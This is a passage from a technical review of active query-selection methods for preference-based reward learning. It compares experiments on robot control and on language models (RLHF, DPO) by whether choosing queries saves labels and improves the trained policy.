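Three of the five methods gained significantly from choosing queries, but the filter did not. Zhou and Biyik conclude that it performs on par with its random version. With chosen queries, the filter beat the ensemble by 0.05. Choosing queries improved the filter by only 0.01, which implies that the filter with random queries also beat the ensemble with chosen ones, by about 0.04. Representing the belief better therefore helped more than choosing better queries.

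The results also depended on the acquisition function. Information gain was the only one of the three that did at least as well as random selection with all five methods. With disagreement as the acquisition function, the filter did much worse than random selection on two tasks, one with the pen and one with a large maze.

The filter's clearest advantage was its speed. It took about 12 minutes to learn from the 60 chosen queries, roughly a fifth of the time the ensemble needed. When Zhou and Biyik limited every method to the same computation per update, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation failed to learn the preferences at all.

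### Better reward models, similar policies

Zhou and Biyik then labelled the recorded behaviour with the average reward from each method's sampled models and trained a policy on it for a million steps, five times per task. In their appendix, all the policies performed about equally well, whether their reward models were learned from random or chosen queries.

The reward models differed widely in how well they predicted held-out answers. In a separate test of how many sampled models each method needs, the filter with 100 samples gave those answers a typical probability of about 0.77, compared with 0.60 for the ensemble of five and 0.50 for guessing. Zhou and Biyik note that others have also found a weak link between reward model accuracy and policy performance, and they do not claim that their method leads to better policies.

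Training on recordings of an expert can hide differences between rewards, because a policy can do well by copying the expert and largely ignoring the reward. Zhou and Biyik checked for this by also training policies with every reward set to zero. On most tasks these policies did worst and those trained on the true reward did best, so the reward did matter.

A ceiling effect is the more likely explanation. Averaged over the tasks, policies trained with chosen queries performed as well as those trained on the true reward, or only slightly worse. Random queries led to similar policies, so there was almost no room for better queries to improve the results. The experiment therefore doesn't support the alignment claim, but it is also a weak test of it. A stronger test would need tasks on which policies trained with random queries perform much worse than those trained on the true reward.

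The labels were also unusually consistent because they came from one simulated annotator. When Zhou and Biyik used comparisons from crowd workers instead, none of the five methods predicted answers better with chosen queries than with random ones.

### Queries about what the policy currently does

Another possible explanation for weak results is that the queries covered the wrong behaviour. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that queries chosen to improve the reward model overall often do little to improve the policy in training. Their method, QPA, draws queries from the policy's recent behaviour and also changes which stored experience the policy trains on. They report that QPA needs substantially fewer labels and less training experience. Because QPA makes both changes, its overall improvement can't be attributed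 to the queries alone.

As with language models, reward errors on behaviour that the policy never produces have no direct effect on a policy-gradient update. Suppose a robot has learned to walk, but old recordings show it falling in many ways. The reward model may be very uncertain about which fall is worst, but reducing that uncertainty won't help the robot walk faster.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, built this idea into a selection rule with three stages:

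1. **Likely under the current policy.** The algorithm calculates how probable each stored recording is under the current policy and samples from those that are more probable than average.
2. **Uncertain.** It cuts the sampled recordings into clips and pairs them at random. It discards pairs for which all the reward models in an ensemble predict the same winner, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability.
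3. **Diverse.** It uses clustering, as described earlier, to avoid asking about near-duplicates.

In the first stage, the chance of sampling a recording is proportional to how far its log-probability is above the average. If three recordings have log-probabilities of −10, −20 and −60, the average is −30. The algorithm samples the first recording with probability 2/3, the second with probability 1/3, and never samples the third. In the second stage, a pair with predictions of 0.48 and 0.52 passes the filter but ranks near the bottom, because the gap is only 0.04. The rule avoids most of the near-ties that selecting by entropy would choose.

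Feng and colleagues compared DUO with PEBBLE, QPA and three other methods on three walking and running tasks and four robot arm tasks. They ran each method five times per task, with label budgets ranging from 200 to 10,000. DUO achieved the best final performance on five tasks and was slightly behind QPA on Cheetah Run. On Door Open, all methods reached about the same final performance, but DUO learned faster and used only about 2,760 queries.

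DUO also spread its queries over more of the training run, because its clustering stage often selected fewer pairs than the round's budget allowed. The longer querying period could have helped regardless of which pairs DUO chose. When Feng and colleagues gave the other methods a similarly long period on Quadruped, all of them improved, but DUO still performed best. Removing any one of DUO's three stages made it perform worse.

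One person who already knew the task also trained a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. After 150 queries, the robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand. Because only one person took part, this is closer to a demonstration than a test.

The policy-gradient argument does not fully describe these experiments. DUO trains its policies with an algorithm that also learns from stored behaviour of earlier policies, so reward errors on that behaviour can still affect training. But if the argument is broadly right, it is a problem for asking queries before training, when the only current policy is the starting one. A robot's starting policy behaves nothing like the trained one. Information Directed Reward Learning, discussed in the previous section, avoids this problem by training candidate policies, which takes a lot of computation.

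### A selection rule that favours predicted winners

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, measured the contribution of query selection on ten robot-arm tasks. Their system learns how the arm and nearby objects move, then plans actions that promise either a high reward or new information. It also has its own rule for selecting queries. If p is each reward model's predicted probability that the first clip wins, the score is:

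average of p + standard deviation of p

Each task had a budget of 500 to 10,000 labels. Nabail and colleagues switched off one part of the system at a time and measured the success rate averaged over the whole training run, so faster learning also raised this average.

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 76.1% |
| Without the selection rule | 69.3% |
| Without the planning bonus for uncertain movements | 69.8% |
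| Without the planning bonus for uncertain long-term value | 74.3% |
| Without the planning bonus for uncertain reward | 75.5% |
| Without any of these | 62.6% |

Removing the selection rule lowered the average success rate more than removing any other single part, and success fell on all ten tasks. More than a third of the total drop came from the Sweep Into task, where success fell from 36.4% to 11.2% and varied a lot between runs. The comparison is also uneven, because the full system had 10 to 15 runs per task and the reduced versions had five.

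This is direct evidence that query selection can improve a policy, but the improvement may not come from reducing uncertainty, because the rule often prefers pairs with a clear predicted winner. If every reward model gives the first clip a 0.99 probability of winning, the pair scores 0.99, although the answer would provide almost no information. If half the models predict 0.88 and the other half 0.12, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.38. That pair's answer would provide 0.47 bits, but its score is only 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.88. Pairs with a clear predicted winner may help by confirming what good behaviour looks like, or by correcting the reward model when it is confidently wrong.

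Nabail and colleagues also replaced their rule with the two standard measures of uncertainty, disagreement and entropy, on several of the harder tasks, and both did worse. On Door Open, the full system had an average success rate of 70.7%. Switching off the selection rule reduced it only to 68.9%, but selecting the queries with the highest entropy reduced it to 0.1%.

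## Language-model experiments that measure the reward model

To compare query-selection rules by their effect on a language model, researchers must train a language model several times for each rule. Many avoid this by evaluating only the reward model. They measure how often it gives the higher score to the output that annotators preferred, or they use it to select the best of N samples and then score the selected sample. These tests give direct evidence about whether selecting queries saves labels, but only indirect evidence about whether it improves the language model's alignment.

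Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found no benefit from choosing queries. Four later groups reported gains, under different conditions.

| Study | Who answered the queries | What the researchers measured | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | People | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | 5 |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Simulated annotator | Quality of the best of 100 outputs | 5 |
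| Shen and colleagues | Simulated annotators | Ranking of 500 outputs, quality of the best one | 5 |
| Cercola and colleagues | Simulated annotator | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | 3, then 1 |
| Zhao and Jun | People | Accuracy on held-out comparisons, quality of the best of 8 outputs | 50 |

Gleave and Irving used summaries of Reddit posts. The other four groups used dialogue data that the AI company Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless assistants.

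### An ensemble that disagreed about the wrong pairs

Gleave and Irving took about 93,000 comparisons that people had already labelled and hid the labels. At each step, their algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the highest-scoring one, up to 4,096 labels. The reward models were copies of one language model with 417 million parameters. They gave each copy a new, randomly initialised final layer and trained it on its own random half of the labelled data.

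The experiment compared three rules for choosing preference queries with random selection. One picked the pair whose predicted preference was closest to even, one picked the pair with the highest variance across the ensemble's predictions, and one used a form of Thompson sampling. None produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection, either on Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles.

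A rule like the first one favours pairs on which the answers are nearly random, and the noise in these answers varied a lot between pairs. Ensemble variance should avoid that problem, but it did no better.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the people with a reward model trained on all the human labels. They then knew the true probability of every answer and could compare each prediction's error with the ensemble's uncertainty. The correlation was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. If both quantities were normally distributed, the most uncertain of 16 pairs would have an expected error about 0.6 standard deviations above average at a correlation of 0.36, compared with 1.8 if the uncertainty estimates were perfect.

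Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Staying close to the pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed, but if they are right, it also removes the disagreement that an algorithm needs to choose queries well. They did not test this by pretraining several models separately, though *Helping or Herding?* later found that shared pretraining does limit diversity.

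The task also left little room for improvement. The 417-million-parameter model agreed with only 62% of the test labels when trained on the entire dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The algorithm could choose only among existing pairs, and Gleave and Irving point out that newly generated pairs might have been more informative.

The redundancy within batches described earlier also affects these experiments, since a whole batch may consist of one unfamiliar kind of prompt. One remedy is to add a term to the score that measures the entropy of the chosen prompts, using the language model's internal features, so that prompts unlike those already labelled score higher.

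### Choosing from 100 outputs

Dwaracherla and colleagues gave their algorithms far more pairs to choose from. For each prompt, Google's small language model Gemini Nano generated 100 outputs, which form 4,950 possible pairs. The simulated annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and fitted to human comparisons. Its choices matched people's in 75.5% of held-out comparisons about helpfulness.

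This annotator sometimes picked the worse output, unlike the simulated annotators of Christiano and Gao. It gave the same answer to a repeated query 62% of the time on average, as expected if it picked the better output about 74% of the time.

After training, the reward model picked the best of 100 outputs for each of 2,048 new prompts. The researchers calculated the probability that the simulated annotator would prefer this output to a single ordinary output from Gemini Nano, and called the average the win rate. They compared four ways of choosing the pair to label:

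- **Passive:** take two random outputs.
- **Boltzmann:** draw two outputs at random, with higher chances for those that an ordinary reward model scores highly.
- **Infomax:** take the pair for which the predicted probability varies most across ten small networks.
- **Double Thompson sampling:** take the best output under each of two rewards drawn from the same ten networks.

Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rate. It needed about 3,000 queries to match what passive selection achieved with 30,000, and the relative saving appeared to grow with the amount of data.

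Part of that saving probably has little to do with uncertainty, because the test measures how well a model recognises the very best outputs, and double Thompson sampling mostly selects good outputs for its queries. Boltzmann selection also favours good outputs, but it did clearly worse. The two methods' reward models predicted single answers about equally well, while the ten networks used for double Thompson sampling were much better at predicting several answers jointly. This suggests that the uncertainty estimates did contribute.

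Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting queries regardless of whether the answers would help find good outputs. A best-of-100 test does not measure whether poor outputs are ranked correctly, so infomax might have scored better on a test that covered all pairs.

### Fisher information and comparisons across prompts

Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on outputs from three open language models, Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. They used public reward models to answer the preference queries. The reward model they trained was a small network that took stored features as input and had 64 units in each hidden layer. The Fisher information matrix for its last layer therefore had only 64 rows and columns, which made D-optimal selection very fast.

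Shen and colleagues generated 500 outputs for each of 2,000 test prompts. They checked how closely the learned ranking matched the annotating reward model's ranking, and how highly that model scored the learned ranking's top output. D-optimal design did best on both measures and varied less between runs than the alternatives. It worked about equally well whether it used only the current batch or also the information from earlier answers. They report the gains as learning curves and do not state how many labels the method saved overall.

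D-optimal design performed better than several other rules, including the entropy of the predicted answer, BatchBALD, and the largest predicted gap in reward. Melikidze and colleagues favour the last of these when they collect data for training policies.

D-optimal design worked better with smaller batches, while the other rules showed no clear trend. With smaller batches, the model is retrained more often, so the predicted probabilities and last-layer features used to choose queries are more up to date. Shen and colleagues suspect that the approach works because a large language model's features are already close to linear in the reward. If so, it would work less well where the features don't capture what people care about. Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how accurate such local approximations are for deep reward models.

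Shen and colleagues also let the algorithms pair outputs from different prompts. An annotator might have to judge whether a recipe answers one request better than a travel tip answers another. This raises the number of possible pairs per round from 22,500 to about 12.5 million, but the algorithms still scored only 20,000 of them, so scoring more pairs cannot explain the results. In most cases, comparisons across prompts improved efficiency for every rule, and the entropy rule gained most. A likely reason is that two outputs with nearly equal rewards for the same prompt are often near-duplicates, while two from different prompts usually have very different features.

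Whether this would work with people is less clear. A reward model can compare any two outputs because it gives each a number. But comparing outputs for the same prompt leaves an arbitrary constant in the reward for that prompt, as the first section explained. If a simulated annotator learned only from such comparisons, its answers across prompts would partly reflect those constants rather than anyone's judgment. Shen and colleagues argue that the method is sound if people judge all outputs by one common reward, but they acknowledge that the reward may change so sharply between prompts that answers about one help little with another.

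### Larger gains from fewer runs

Cercola and colleagues used Pythia-70M, the smallest language model in any of these studies, with a Laplace approximation on the last layer. They used PairRM, a public model that compares outputs, as the annotator. In the baseline, each pair consisted of two random samples from the policy.

Their rule samples a reward from the belief and picks the output that scores highest under it. The setting α controls how the rule picks a second output to compare with the first. At α = 1, it draws the second output at random, favoring outputs with higher scores. At α = 0, it picks the output for which the predicted result of the comparison is most uncertain. Values in between mix the two methods. The table shows the reward model's accuracy on unseen prompts.

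| Labels | Runs | Random pairs | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3 | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 | 1 | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

Cercola and colleagues describe the best results as improvements of 6% and 14%. In percentage points, the gains are 3.6 and 8.6.

The smaller experiment is suggestive at best. The standard deviation between runs was 2.2 points for random pairs and 1.4 points for α = 0.5. With three runs each, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.09, without correcting for picking the best of five settings. However, all five settings had a higher average than random pairs.

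The larger gain comes from a single run of each method. The reward model trained on random pairs also did slightly worse with 3,500 labels than with 1,400, although the second test used a different number of prompts. Much of the 8.6-point gap therefore exists because the baseline did not improve with more data. This could be due to chance or a problem with the training, and a single run is not enough to tell which.

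With 3,500 labels, the best setting was α = 1, which doesn't favor uncertain comparisons when choosing the rival. Cercola and colleagues explain that exploring becomes less useful as the reward model improves. Infomax followed a similar pattern in experiments by Dwaracherla and colleagues.

### Pairs whose winner is already clear

Zhao and Jun object to designs that only narrow confidence intervals. Suppose the estimated margin is 3 ± 2 for one pair of outputs and 0.2 ± 1 for another. A rule that targets the widest interval selects the first pair, even though its interval runs from 1 to 5 and the winner is already clear. The second pair's interval runs from −0.8 to 1.2, so either output could be better.

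Their simpler algorithm gives each pair the score:

half-width of the interval − size of the estimated margin

The score is how much the interval has to shrink on each side before it excludes zero. The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.8, so the algorithm queries the second.

They also derive an ideal way to divide a label budget among the pairs. Where G-optimal design minimises the largest standard error of any margin, they minimise the largest value of

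standard error of the margin / size of the true margin

A pair with a margin of 2 can then have ten times the standard error of a pair with a margin of 0.2, so it needs far fewer answers.

Nobody knows the true margins in advance, so a second algorithm estimates them in rounds:

1. Ask an initial set of queries and fit a first estimate of the reward.
2. Calculate the best division of labels under the current estimate, collect those labels and refit.
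3. Remove every pair whose estimated margin exceeds a threshold from the list of undecided pairs, then halve the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no undecided pairs remain.
5. Ask all the queries from step 2 again, and fit the final reward model to the new answers alone.

The last step is resource-intensive, but the proof requires it because the confidence interval that Zhao and Jun use is valid only if the choice of queries did not depend on the answers used to fit the model.

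They proved that, with high probability, the final model ranks every pair in the pool correctly. Up to logarithmic factors, the main term in the number of labels is proportional to ρ*, the square of the smallest achievable value of the ratio above. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only the worst case, whereas ρ* is small when the set of pairs is easy.

They also proved a lower bound on the number of labels that any equally reliable algorithm needs. Apart from constants and logarithms, ρ* exceeds that bound by a factor of at most 1/(8κ), where κ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest margin. This maximum factor is 1.2 if the largest margin is 2, and 19 if it is 5. The theory assumes a linear reward with known features, and no exact ties.

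Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm can need far fewer labels than a rule that targets the widest interval. Suppose there are d pairs, each of which depends on a different feature, and all have a margin of 1 except one, whose margin is ε. Targeting the widest interval spreads queries about equally across the pairs, so it needs on the order of d/ε² labels. Zhao and Jun's algorithm stops querying a pair once its winner is clear, so it needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the widest-interval rule needs 10,000 labels and Zhao and Jun's algorithm needs 200.

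Half of those 200 labels go to the one close pair. With ε = 0.01, the close pair would need about 10,000 labels and the other 99 pairs about 99 in total. As explained earlier, though, ordering such a close pair correctly hardly matters for a policy.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on Anthropic's human comparisons, fitting a linear reward to frozen features from a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters. They chose 50 pairs at a time and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. Their algorithm consistently produced a more accurate reward than random selection and four other selection rules. D-optimal design did well early and then improved little. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated margins gave poor results at first but nearly caught up.

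Each pair in this dataset has one recorded answer, so asking about it again would reveal nothing new. The theory relies on asking about close pairs many times, but in the experiment the algorithm could learn more about a close pair only from other pairs with similar features.

Zhao and Jun also had each trained reward model choose the best of eight outputs from another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for 1,000 new prompts. Two public reward models judged the choices. Zhao and Jun report their rule's improvement as a percentage of the competing rule's gain over a random choice. For example, if a random output scores 0, the competing rule's choice scores 1.00 and theirs scores 1.05, the improvement is 5%. Their rule improved on all five competing rules at all three label budgets and with both judges, but some confidence intervals included zero. Its advantage over D-optimal design was among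 the smaller ones.

On synthetic data with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, a practical version of the round-based algorithm also established the winner with confidence for the most pairs. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated margins did worst by far. It concentrated on the hard pairs, which all differed in much the same way, and left many of the easy ones uncertain.

### What held-out comparisons can show

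Zhao and Jun's results help to explain Gleave and Irving's negative result from 2022. Zhao and Jun also used human answers and a fixed set of existing pairs, so neither condition rules out a benefit from choosing queries. But they kept the language model frozen and ran each method 50 times instead of five. Ten times as many runs shrink the standard error by a factor of about three, so Zhao and Jun could have detected a small gain that Gleave and Irving missed.

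Choosing queries by uncertainty alone was unreliable in these studies. Ensemble variance did no better than random selection in one study and worse than double Thompson sampling in another. In a third, choosing the widest interval did worse than a rule that also considers the estimated margin. Uncertainty alone can be enough in related tasks. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, trained models that judge each step of a mathematical solution. Labelling only the most uncertain examples halved the annotation and gave similar or better performance. The labels were a stronger language model's verdicts on steps rather than comparisons.

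All five groups that studied comparisons started from general language models. Starting from existing reward models might have made the chosen queries more useful, given what *RewardUQ* found about starting points.

Noise in the held-out answers makes real improvements look smaller. If annotators have a 74% chance of picking the better output in each pair, even a perfect reward model agrees with only 74% of their answers. If a reward model goes from identifying the better output in 80% of pairs to 90%, its measured accuracy rises only from 64% to 69%. A measured gain of two or three points may therefore reflect a larger real improvement.

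It may not matter for a policy, because accuracy weights every pair equally and ignores the size of the margins.

Best-of-N tests are closer to policy training because they score the output that the reward model selects. But the reward model can select only from outputs the starting model already produces, so these tests seldom expose the rare outputs whose reward it overestimates and that reinforcement learning can make common. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's performance affects the language model trained on it.

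## Language-model experiments that measure the trained policy

A reward model's good score on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee a good policy. The more direct test is to train one policy on the answers to chosen queries and another on the answers to random queries, then compare the policies.

The result depends partly on how the policy learns from the answers to the queries. The proposal relies on a reward model and reinforcement learning, but most experiments with language models use DPO, which trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. A belief about the reward can still determine which pairs are labelled, but the policy learns only from those pairs. These experiments therefore test whether the chosen pairs make good training examples, not whether reducing uncertainty about the reward improves the policy.

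### A reward model first, then reinforcement learning

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, came closest to testing the proposal as it stands. Their algorithm, APO, assumes that the reward is linear in fixed features. It searches all the prompts in a pool and picks the pair of outputs with the highest value of

√(zᵀF⁻¹z)

This is the standard deviation of the margin under the current belief, where z and F are defined as in optimal design. APO therefore queries the pair whose margin is least certain.

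Das and colleagues proved that, under Bradley–Terry answers and bounded features, the regret on the worst prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of queries. They also proved that choosing prompts at random can fail badly by the same measure. Suppose a pool has 1,000 prompts with two outputs each. The outputs differ in the same way for 999 of the prompts, while the last pair also differs in a feature that no other comparison involves. In their construction, ten random queries have at least a 98% chance of leaving the fitted reward ranking the wrong output higher for the last prompt. The loss on that prompt is 6.9 in reward, but the average over all 1,000 prompts is only 0.007, which a developer who cares about average quality would barely notice.

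For the experiments, they simplified the rule by replacing F with the plain sum of zzᵀ and choosing a whole batch of top-scoring pairs at once. Since the features are fixed, the simplified score doesn't depend on any answer, so the algorithm could have listed every query before an annotator saw the first one. This resembles the robot-control procedure of Zhan and colleagues, which also plans its queries to cover the feature space. Asghari and colleagues instead update the reward model and the policy together as answers arrive, so their experiment tests asking for preferences throughout training.

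The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews from IMDb. The hidden reward was a sentiment classifier's positivity score, and the preferred output in each pair was always the more positive one. The pool contained 5,000 comparisons. A reward model fitted to 5% of them, chosen by APO, ranked held-out pairs more accurately than one fitted to a random 40%.

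Das and colleagues then trained two policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The first used a reward model fitted to 10% of the comparisons, chosen by APO, and the second used the reward model fitted to the random 40%. The classifier scored the first policy's output higher 60% of the time. APO therefore produced a better policy with a quarter of the labels, which supports both the label-saving claim and the alignment claim.

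The task was easy for the method, though, because the intended reward covered a single quality, the answers contained no noise, and the classifier that defined the preferences also scored the policies. The paper does not state how many times the researchers repeated the training.

The second experiment gave both methods the same number of labels. The researchers fitted reward models to 2,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dialogue data and used PPO to train policies from Gemma 2B on about 500 prompts. A public 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the results on 2,000 new prompts, and APO's policy again won 60 to 40.

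The pool of comparisons in this experiment favoured careful selection. In the dialogue data, about 43% of comparisons had a reward margin of less than one point in either direction. Das and colleagues raised that share to 56% and reduced the share of easy comparisons, noting that random sampling was more likely to do badly on such a mix. A rule that seeks large feature differences probably avoids many near-ties, so its advantage over random sampling might be smaller on ordinary data.

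These experiments show that the selection rule helped. They do not report how much uncertainty about the reward remained under each method, so they do not show how closely the policy's quality follows that uncertainty.

### Uncertain pairs and pairs with a clear winner

Melikidze and colleagues ran a far larger comparison, which used about 200,000 GPU hours including preliminary work. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight models generated one output each. The models came from 12 families and ranged from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. A selection rule then picked two of the 30 outputs. A judge model, Qwen 3 235B, rated every output from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the output of the two with the higher average won.

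The selection rules used an ensemble of 20 small heads, which the researchers updated after every 64 prompts. Each rule chose which outputs to compare but not which prompts to use, so every prompt received one comparison under every rule.

Five of the rules show what matters most:

- **Random:** take any two outputs.
- **InfoMax:** take the pair with the widest confidence interval for the probability that one output wins.
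- **Double Thompson sampling:** take the highest output in each of two draws from the belief.
- **Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS):** take the highest output in one draw and the lowest in another.
- **DeltaUCB:** take the pair with the largest margin under the most optimistic assumptions, which means the upper bound for one output minus the lower bound for the other.

To see how they differ, suppose the ensemble estimates the reward as 3 ± 0.5 for a strong output, 1 ± 2 for an erratic one and −3 ± 0.5 for a weak one.

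| Pair | Range of the margin | Range of the win probability | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong against erratic | −0.5 to 4.5 | 0.38 to 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Erratic against weak | 1.5 to 6.5 | 0.82 to 0.998 | 0.18 |
| Strong against weak | 5 to 7 | 0.993 to 0.999 | 0.006 |

InfoMax picks the strong and erratic outputs to compare. Double Thompson sampling does too, because the weak output never ranks first. DeltaUCB picks the strong and weak outputs, where the optimistic margin is 7, and DRTS makes the same choice about 97% of the time. The answer to that query could provide less than 0.06 bits of information, so these two gap-seeking rules choose a query whose answer the ensemble already predicts with confidence.

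Melikidze and colleagues used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 on each rule's data. Before this training, the model could follow instructions but had not learned from preferences. They measured its average gain on four benchmarks of mathematics (GSM8K), instruction following (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and general answer quality as rated by another language model (AlpacaEval 2). They also trained a new reward model on each dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, a set of questions with known best answers.

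The table also includes two rules that don't use uncertainty estimates. MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 outputs and pairs the highest-rated with the lowest-rated. DeltaQwen pairs the output of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one and treats the larger model's output as preferred, without asking the judge.

| Selection rule | Judge's rating of preferred and rejected output | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
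|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | 3.7 and 3.2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 and 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Random | 4.5 and 3.6 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| MaxMin | 4.9 and 1.6 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 and 2.1 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DRTS | 4.8 and 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.5 and 2.9 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as noise. By that standard, InfoMax produced a clearly worse policy than random pairs did, but an equally good reward model. Data adequate for learning the reward can therefore be poor for training a policy with DPO.

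Melikidze and colleagues attribute the split to the gap in quality between the two outputs in each comparison. Double Thompson sampling mostly compares two excellent outputs, so the rejected output is often nearly as good as the preferred one, and the comparison gives the policy little guidance. InfoMax often selects small, older models because their quality is hard to predict. Its preferred outputs averaged only 3.7, so the policy learned to favour mediocre text over slightly worse text.

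When the gap between the two responses is large, the label is less noisy and the policy learns a clearer distinction. This kind of training depends little on whether the label was uncertain beforehand, so a comparison can be a good training example for a policy even if it provides almost no new information about the reward.

DeltaQwen is the strongest evidence for this explanation. It used no belief about the reward and no labels, yet its policy did best. Its reward model did worst, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to the narrow range of outputs from just two models.

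InfoMax only roughly approximates expected information gain, because it adds up the uncertainty about the two outputs as if they were unrelated. If the ensemble members that score one output highly also score the other highly, they may agree on the margin between the two even though they disagree on each score. A rule that calculated information gain from the members' margins would avoid such pairs, but it still wouldn't favor pairs with large gaps in quality.

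### How well the gap-seeking rules hold up

The main results probably overstate the gains from DRTS and DeltaUCB somewhat. In a separate test with five random seeds, their average policy gains were 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. Their reward models' gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as with random pairs in the main experiment. Melikidze and colleagues tuned the settings of each uncertainty-based rule on the same benchmarks they report. InfoMax received as much tuning as the others, so a lack of tuning does not explain its poor result.

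AlpacaEval 2 also dominates the averages, because scores rose far more on it than on the other benchmarks. Without it, the methods rank in the same order, with average gains of 0.083 for DRTS, 0.067 for DeltaUCB, 0.036 for random pairs and 0.016 for InfoMax, but much of the remaining advantage comes from TruthfulQA.

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than policies trained on 60,000 random ones. On three other collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts each, both rules again achieved at least twice the gain from random pairs, while InfoMax achieved less than half the gain from random pairs.

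The advantage depends heavily on the training method. The researchers repeated the comparison, replacing DPO with IPO, which maximises how often the policy beats a fixed opponent, and with SimPO, which scores outputs by their average log-probability per token.

| Selection rule | Gain with DPO | Gain with IPO | Gain with SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | 0.016 | −0.264 | 0.013 |
| Random | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
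| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.126 | 0.175 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |

With SimPO, the gap-seeking rules beat random pairs by at most 0.015, about one standard deviation between training runs. Changing the training method while using random pairs improved results more than changing the selection rule while using DPO, although nearly all of that improvement came from AlpacaEval 2. InfoMax did badly with all three training methods, and with IPO its policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the mathematics problems.

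The gain also depended on which models supplied the candidate outputs, because a rule that selects for large gaps needs some bad outputs to choose from. In a separate experiment with DRTS and DPO, the policy gained 0.112 with outputs from all 30 models but only 0.017 with outputs from the 15 largest. With outputs from just the five largest and five smallest models, it gained 0.090.

In all these experiments, a language model replaced human annotators. Its choices matched the preferences recorded in the original dataset 77% of the time and human judgments on AlpacaEval data 63% of the time. The reward ensemble also had a better-trained starting point than a developer might have, because it was built on a Skywork reward model from the extensively trained series that *RewardUQ* tested. The gap-seeking rules could therefore probably identify bad outputs from the start.

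### Choosing among the policy's own outputs

Other experiments use only candidate outputs generated by the policy, not outputs from 30 other models. Zhao and Jun count *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) among the first formal treatments of active learning for RLHF. According to Das and colleagues, the paper's algorithm actively chooses the prompt and one output but draws the other output at random. They argue that this wastes labels, because an annotator will almost always prefer a carefully chosen output to a random one. On the film-review task, APO's policy had a higher win rate against the starting model than the policy trained with a DPO version of this algorithm.

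Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, designed a rule for DPO. The rule selects the pairs whose two outputs differ most in the reward implied by the policy. An output's implied reward rises as the output becomes more probable than it was at the start of training. If the policy strongly favours one output and the annotator prefers the other, DPO makes a large correction. In some experiments, the researchers first narrowed the pool to high-entropy prompts, for which the policy's outputs varied a lot.

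This is nearly the reverse of Ji and colleagues' ADPO, which requests labels only for weak preferences and uses the policy's own predictions for the rest.

The experiments used two models with about 800 million parameters, and GPT-4 both answered the queries and judged the results. Each result is an average over nine runs. On film reviews with 256 labels, the policy's output beat the starting model's 82% of the time when the queries chosen were those with the largest implied margins, and 76% when queries were random. With 768 labels, the figures were 90% and 88%. On summaries of Reddit posts with 512 labels, the policy beat human-written summaries 60% of the time using this rule and 56% using random queries. Choosing queries by entropy alone made little difference.

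The rule made no clear difference in the first batch of 128 labels. Before training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so every implied margin is zero. In later batches, the rule selected many pairs that the policy got confidently wrong.

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) returns to uncertainty but measures it on the policy itself. It uses the same kind of formula as APO, with the gradient of the implied reward in place of fixed features. The gradient describes how changing each adjustable parameter would change an output's implied reward. A pair of outputs scores highly if their gradients differ in a direction that earlier queries have covered poorly. To make the calculation practical, the method uses only the gradients of a low-rank adapter and compresses each one to 8,192 numbers.

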